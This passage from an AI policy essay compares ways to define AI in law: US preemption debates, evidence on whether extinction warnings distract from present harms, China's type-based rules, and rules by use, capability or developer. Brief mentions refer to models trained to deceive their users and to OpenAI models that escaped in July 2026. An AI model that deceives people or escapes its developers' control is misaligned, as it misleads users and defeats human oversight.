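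Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January, according to Klaassen, Klonick and Smith (2026) in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*. They expect differences between states to persist but think a federal standard is possible. Trump could still veto a standard he considered too strict.

### Whether talk of extinction distracts from present harms

Some researchers and campaigners also argue that warnings of human extinction distract people from the harms that AI already causes, such as biased decisions. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this claim in three online experiments with 9,300 participants in the United States and 1,500 in Britain.

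Some participants saw no headlines. The others each read five headlines with short introductions on one of three topics: catastrophic risks from AI, its present harms or its benefits. The researchers had used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of *The New York Times*, so that differences in tone would not affect the result. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. In the later experiments, they also rated how likely and how serious those outcomes were.

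Headlines about AI catastrophe raised people's belief that AI could be catastrophic by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, but did not consistently reduce their concern about present harms. The best evidence of distraction came from the second experiment, where people who read these headlines rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. That result narrowly missed statistical significance after correction for the number of tests, and there was no drop in the larger third experiment. Participants there also considered present harms more likely than existential ones.

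These are good experiments on a limited question. People answered after reading five headlines, so the results are weak evidence about the effect of years of news coverage. The "immediate risks" include misinformation and job losses as well as biased decisions, so a combined rating would not detect a shift in someone's concern from credit scores to deepfakes if they remained equally worried about present harms overall.

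*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) also finds the distraction claim largely unsupported. It cites a 2023 analysis that concluded policymakers were not ignoring current harms. A later review, *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), accepts Hoes and Gilardi's result as evidence against the claim that individuals are distracted. It treats as an open question the effect on institutions' agendas, research funding and regulators' attention.

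That question matters more for laws on narrow systems. People can worry about two dangers at once, but a legislative committee can hold only so many hearings and an agency has only so many inspectors. Public worry about AI also does not always lead to support for strict rules on narrow systems. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* summarises earlier surveys in which Americans were optimistic about some uses of AI, particularly in criminal justice.

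The evidence on legislators is indirect. EPIC's *Comments of the Electronic Privacy Information Center* (2026) counts more than 1,200 state bills on AI in 2025 and around 1,400 in the first half of 2026, most of them about limited uses in particular sectors. Legislators are clearly still working on present harms. But of the eight examples EPIC gives to show the range of bills, three are about deepfakes, one is about chatbots, and none is specifically about scoring or face recognition. Tyler Thompson, a lawyer quoted by Stateline, expects states to concentrate on subjects with bipartisan support, such as deepfakes, children's safety and companion chatbots.

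If attention is moving away from scoring programs, it may be shifting more to other present harms than to the risk of extinction. The EU postponed its rules on scoring while its rules on advanced models went ahead, but this is poor evidence either way because the official reasons for the delay were practical.

### The case for a national rule

McDermott Will & Emery's *House Budget Reconciliation Bill Would Delay State AI Regulation* warns that overlapping state requirements make it hard for developers and deployers to comply across the country. This gives supporters of federal override an argument that does not depend on a race for dominance. A small company that sells CV-ranking software nationwide may have to help its customers with an audit in New York City, a notice in Illinois and an explanation in Colorado. A large AI developer can afford lawyers for each state, so the burden may be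 heaviest for makers of narrow systems.

"Fifty" sets of rules is an exaggeration, since EPIC reports that more than four fifths of the bills fail. But if even a tenth of 1,200 bills became law, companies would have to read 120 new laws from a single year. The argument supports one good national rule much better than it supports the halt proposed in 2025, which would have suspended state rules on hiring software for a decade without replacing them with a federal one.

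Some civil-society groups also have reasons to keep the shared label. EFF's *Smart AI Policy Means Examing Its Real Harms and Benefits* (2026) begins with the android Data from *Star Trek* and the autocomplete function that sends emails to the wrong person. It then argues that AI should never be part of a decision to arrest or deport somebody, place a child in foster care or refuse disability payments. An article about chatbots and robots probably reaches people who would not read one about foster care software. EFF still wants rules for particular uses in particular settings, so it can use the interest the broad word attracts without asking for a broad law.

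The broad alliance that defeated the halt in 2025 would be harder to assemble if Congress proposed to override only state laws on automated decisions.

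## Rules by type of system, use, capability or developer

Legislators who want a more precise category than "AI" have four main ways to divide the subject. They can write rules for types of system, such as chatbots, or for uses, such as lending. They can also make a rule depend on what a model can do, or on which company develops it.

### China's rules by type

China has gone furthest in setting separate rules for different types of system, led by its internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC).

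| Rules on | In force since | Main worry | Example of a duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation algorithms | March 2022 | Control of news feeds, pressure on delivery workers | Let users switch recommendations off |
| Deep synthesis | January 2023 | Deepfakes | Label artificial content |
| Generative AI services | August 2023 | Chatbots' answers and training data | Assess security before public release |
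| Labelling | September 2025 | Unmarked artificial content | Add visible and hidden labels |
| Companion services | July 2026 | Emotional dependence | Remind users of the time every two hours |

The best argument for this approach is that each duty can address a specific concern. Letting users switch off a recommendation feed, for example, helps people who dislike being steered but does nothing about forged videos. Regulators can also learn as they go. Sheehan (2023) reports in *China’s AI Regulations and How They Get Made* that CAC officials at first "displayed little understanding of the technical details" when they met companies. The recommendation rules created a register of algorithms, which the CAC then reused for deep synthesis and generative AI.

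Companies that file an algorithm must assess its security themselves. The CAC has seven templates for this, one for each category of algorithm, according to *Understanding the Role of Algorithm Registers in AI Governance Through Comparative Analysis* (Pi, Li and Singh, 2026). The templates for recommendation and ranking focus on bias and manipulation, while those for generative AI focus on national security, misinformation and harmful outputs. New Mexico's failed bill, by contrast, would have required the same "factors in the data" from developers of language models as from developers of loan formulas.

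But the boundaries between types soon became a problem. The CAC and two ministries finalised the deep synthesis rules on 25 November 2022, five days before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The rules already covered software that generates text, but their drafters had deepfakes in mind. They required labels on generated content, which do not make a chatbot's answers true, and they did not address the new concerns about training data. In April 2023 the CAC published a draft on generative AI that covered almost the same applications. Jeremy Daum, a legal scholar who translated both texts, saw little difference between their definitions in The China Project's *China's draft regulations on generative AI, with Kendra Schaefer and Jeremy Daum*.

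The lawyers 解, 任 and 周 (2026) point out in *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* that even China's rules on recommendation algorithms list algorithms that generate content. One product can therefore fall under several sets of rules. Sheehan found that some companies had to make more than five filings for a single app.

So splitting AI by type did not prevent a mismatch between the rules and the technology. The deep synthesis rules were far narrower than the EU's definition of an AI system, yet they were out of date before they took effect. China filled the gap within nine months, a speed that legislators in Brussels or Denver could not count on. Kendra Schaefer, a technology consultant who took part in the same discussion, attributes such speed to a one-party system in which regulators can revise a rule without having to argue with anybody.

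Pi and colleagues counted 5,822 entries in the register by November 2025. Generative AI services made up 67.3% and technical support for generative AI another 20%, which left about one entry in eight for the other five categories. A regulator can learn little about what a product is for from a category that covers two thirds of all entries. These figures count filings rather than use, however, and Shenzhen pays companies up to 1 million yuan for each algorithm they register.

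### Companions and agents

The rules on companion services show how hard it is to define a type of system by its behaviour. The CAC's December 2025 draft covered services that imitate human personality and "engage in emotional interaction with humans". Singer and Sheehan (2026) observed in *China Is Worried About AI Companions. Here's What It's Doing About Them* that nearly any public chatbot could meet this description, since most will respond to a user's feelings if prompted.

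The final text covers only services with ongoing emotional interaction. It excludes others, such as customer service, work assistants and educational tools, according to *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (Latham & Watkins, 2026). The journal article *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现* (董 and 汪, 2026) still finds the key concepts poorly defined. Someone might use a work assistant for spreadsheets by day and talk to it about loneliness every night. The supplier sells a product in an excluded category, but this person also uses it as a companion.

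Hong Yanqing, a legal scholar who helps write Chinese technical standards, proposed a test for such cases while the rules were still in draft. An interaction would count as emotional if it met two of three criteria: the system is actively recognising emotions, the results affect its output, and it has a "structured empathetic style". The duties could then begin partway through a conversation. The test would deal with the work assistant better than a list of products would, but the supplier would have to monitor its users' emotions to know whether the rules applied.

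In May 2026, China's CAC and two other bodies issued guidance that defines agents as systems capable of "autonomous perception, memory, decision-making, interaction, and execution" (translated in Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents*). The guidance calls for a distinction between decisions that only the user may make, those that need the user's authorisation, and those an agent may make alone. This three-way distinction suits the Denver landlord's assistant better than any of the American laws that might apply to it. For example, the assistant could be allowed to read bank statements alone, required to ask before emailing a tenant, and barred from handling the deposits.

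However, the opinions leave regulators to decide where those boundaries lie. They also sort agents by "application scenarios and potential impacts". Agents in sensitive sectors are subject to filing, testing and recalls, while those for office work and entertainment are mostly left to self-regulation. The Chinese authorities thus define agents as a type of system but use their application to decide how strictly to treat them. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) rates the reach of China's rules at 3 for models and outputs but 0 for agents, possibly because the opinions are guidance and not binding law.

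China may not keep its rules separate. A comprehensive AI law has been on the State Council's agenda since 2023, and MLex's *China State Council puts AI, cybersecurity legislation on 2026 agenda* (2026) reports that the council now plans to speed it up.

### Rules by use

Wang and colleagues' main recommendation is to regulate what people do with AI and what happens as a result. As an example, they cite EU legislation on genetically modified crops, which targeted plants altered with recombinant DNA, a method of inserting chosen genetic material. Seed producers turned to mutagenesis, in which they expose plants to chemicals or radiation and keep any useful random mutations. The resulting crops also have altered genes, and Wang and colleagues say they may be at least as risky as the regulated ones. The legal scholar Dan Burk calls such evasions "perverse innovations".

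The example is slightly oversimplified. Breeders had used radiation and chemicals for decades before the EU regulated genetic modification, so the law can at most have made those methods more attractive. But regulating one technique does give people a reason to switch to another that the law doesn't cover. A lender could escape a statute on scoring programs by switching to a language model.

Their next recommendation allows for exceptions. Legislators may regulate a technology by its technical properties if three conditions hold:

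1. Rules on use or consequences are demonstrably impractical.
2. The risk is severe, plausible and attributable to the technology itself.
3. The benefits of the technical rule outweigh its harms.

Wang and colleagues generally prefer to regulate how AI is used, but they suggest that a required filter against sexual images of real people might be a justified exception, because an image generator does the harm instantly, cheaply and at scale. They also mention the argument for banning face recognition outright, which would be a technical rule for a narrow system. Models that could help somebody make a biological weapon are another strong candidate for an exception, because rules on use would do little to prevent that harm. These exceptions bring their position closer to the EU's chapter on general-purpose models than their general preference suggests.

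Wang and colleagues also recommend looking at the whole "risk chain", the series of steps that leads to a harm. In a biological attack, the attacker forms an intention and an idea, obtains genetic data, turns the data into a living organism, and then grows, tests and releases it. AI may shorten the early steps by summarising research or designing experiments. The later steps still require materials and a laboratory, so governments can screen orders for biological materials and license researchers, regardless of which AI model an attacker uses. This advice is practical, but it depends on attackers still needing controlled materials and a laboratory. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that AI might find a way to make a weapon from ingredients nobody controls.

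Rules on use can also cover too much. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), Ball and Ramakrishnan criticise HB 1709, a Texas bill that legislators considered until March 2025. The bill's definition of a decision covered anything that could materially affect access to a job, a loan or another important service. They argue that a small business might have needed an impact assessment merely to advertise a job on social media, because an algorithm chooses who sees the advertisement. By their own account the bill exempted small businesses, but a larger employer might still have needed the assessment.

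Their more serious objection is that some dangers arise before anyone uses a model. If training has left a model inclined to deceive people, its users will rarely be able to detect this and may be deceived themselves.

### Rules by capability

A rule could instead apply to any model that can do something dangerous, such as guide a novice through making a pathogen. Such a rule addresses the danger directly, whereas a compute threshold is only a proxy for it. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-mini, a small model that beat many larger ones at mathematics and programming. Ball and Ramakrishnan think it almost certainly fell below the threshold in California's vetoed bill. A programming test would have revealed its ability.

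The EU act's category of "high-impact capabilities" already contains part of this idea. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, wants the US Congress to have a federal standards body write a definition based on the capabilities that matter for each risk. According to LawAI's *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*, there was already wide agreement in 2024 that the law should treat the most advanced systems as a separate category, but governments and companies defined that category differently.

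The main weakness of capability-based rules is that somebody has to measure the capability before the rule applies. If a law covers every model that scores above 60% on a test of practical virology, a developer who suspects that its model would score 65% can stay outside the law by not running the test. Ball and Ramakrishnan warn of this incentive not to test, which is particularly harmful because the public depends on developers for most of what it knows about these risks.

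Legislators could respond by making every large developer run the test. They would then need another rule to define "large", probably based on computation or money. The law would also have to specify how long a model may reason and which tools it may use during the test. Otherwise, two honest testers could disagree about whether the same model meets the threshold.

### Rules by developer

Ball and Ramakrishnan would apply rules to the companies that build the most advanced models. Their sample text covers any developer that spent more than $1 billion on general AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to spend that much in the current one. They offer the figure only as an illustration.

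Some supporters of regulating AI developers, rather than only their models, compare them with banks. Regulators can approve a medicine as a product because it rarely becomes more dangerous after it leaves the factory, but they supervise banks as institutions because a bank can quickly make a safe product risky by changing how it operates. An AI company might similarly create risks that are not properties of a model, for example by failing to guard a valuable training method or by hiring somebody who sabotages its safety tests.

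This approach also avoids arguments over when an altered model becomes a new one. A company could report at regular intervals on any major new capabilities it had found, whether they came from fresh training, new tools or many small models working together. The approach would also help with accidents during development, because a duty on the company could apply from the first day of training. By contrast, the EU act exempts testing before release, which complicates any case over the OpenAI models that escaped in July 2026.

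No law yet follows the proposal fully. California's law on frontier models comes close, because its heaviest duties depend on a developer's revenue as well as on computation. Lawfare reports that the US executive branch is considering a self-regulatory organisation whose rules would legally bind every frontier developer. Critics fear that it would stifle development or fall under the industry's control.

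A company might try to avoid regulation by dividing its spending among subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that banking and labour law already have tests for companies under common control, and that the tactic would be easy to spot among so few firms. They concede that if dangerous models from smaller developers spread widely, regulating the largest companies will not be enough, and they have no "very good answer" for the rest.

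Their sample text also distinguishes models by type. It counts only spending on models meant to perform "a wide range of intellectual tasks", so a company could spend $2 billion a year on models that design proteins without being covered by the law.

### Three hard cases

If a bank tells a language model to score loan applicants from 1 to 100, rules on lending decisions apply, as they would with any other software. Rules by type of system are less reliable. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026) notes that China's measures on generative AI cover services to the public and not internal use. The bank is also not recommending content, so it would probably have no duties under either those measures or China's rules on content recommendation, though China's law on personal information would still protect the applicants' data. A rule based on dangerous capabilities would not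 cover this use, because scoring loans is not a dangerous capability. A rule on large developers might bind the model's maker, but not the bank.

Most of these results are reversed for Evo 2, the model that generates DNA. Rules on use would do little to stop someone who wanted to misuse it, though screening orders for biological materials might. A capability rule would suit it well if the rule covered specialised models and required somebody to test them. A rule that applied only to developers spending $1 billion a year on AI would miss it, because the research institute that led its development spends far less. Legislators could write a rule for biological design tools as a type, but they would have to think of it in advance.

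For the last case, suppose a shopping centre tells an AI agent to find out who broke a window. The agent sends a picture from a security camera to a face-matching service, which returns eight candidates. The supplier expects a person to compare all eight with the picture. Instead, the agent emails the first name to the security desk, and guards turn an innocent man away the next morning.

The matcher worked as its supplier intended, and the agent completed its task. With separate rules for face matchers and agents, each supplier could comply while nobody took responsibility for the missing human check. China's opinions on agents call for closer security management of the tools that agents use, but that passage is about supply-chain security, not mistaken identity. A rule on identifying people would cover the shopping centre if it were based on what actually happened. It would less clearly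 apply under a test of intended purpose, because the centre asked for a culprit and never mentioned faces.

| | Language model scores loans | Specialised biology model | Agent uses a face matcher |
|---|---|---|---|
| By type | Easily misses it | Covers it only if legislators name the type | Covers both parts, but may miss how they combine |
| By use | Covers it well | Does little against deliberate misuse | Covers it if actual use is what counts |
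| By capability | Misses it | Covers it well if someone must test narrow models | Mostly misses it |
| By developer | May bind the model's maker, not the bank | Misses a small developer | May bind the model's maker, not the centre or the matcher's supplier |

Rules on use work best in the loan and mistaken-identity cases and worst in the case of the biology model, where a capability rule is strongest. The cases are a somewhat unfair test of regulation by developer, because Ball and Ramakrishnan designed it for what happens inside the largest AI companies and expressly set narrow systems aside.

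### The case for keeping one category

Defenders of a single category can point out that cases like the loan example are becoming common, because language models now do work that used to need a scoring program. An applicant who is denied a loan because of her ethnicity suffers the same harm whichever system made the decision. Wang and colleagues agree that a general-purpose model raises the familiar concerns about fairness and transparency when a company uses it for lending or hiring. Their crop example also counts against a separate law for such models, because each new legal boundary gives companies a reason to redesign their products to fall under the easier rules.

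Britain already uses a broad category. Since February 2024, central government departments have had to publish a record of every algorithmic tool that interacts directly with the public or significantly influences decisions that affect people. Officials don't have to decide whether a program is intelligent before they register it. Pi and colleagues explain that the term "algorithmic tool" covers everything from simple statistical models to generative AI, and about a tenth of the registered tools follow hand-written rules.

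The register also shows a drawback of a broad category. It uses the same template for a chatbot that answers civil servants' questions about personnel matters and a police tool that grades the risk of further domestic abuse, although a mistake by the police tool could get somebody killed. A generic form may be good enough for telling the public that a tool exists, but it would be a poor basis for deciding whether the police should use it. The government does not review entries or penalise departments that fail to register, and there were only about 80 records by 2025.

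Companies can exploit any boundary, including one based on use, which weakens the argument from redesign. Under Colorado's law, the Denver landlord could avoid most duties by asking for summaries of the applications instead of a ranking. A rule can also do some good by prompting a redesign. If a bank replaced its language model with a published points scheme to escape a rule on opaque software, applicants could check their own scores.

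The point about discrimination is much harder to answer. Rules against it should probably cover every kind of software, so that a rejected borrower has the same protection whether the bank used a formula, a chatbot or an agent. But this supports a common rule only for discrimination, and a legislator could still add spending limits for agents.
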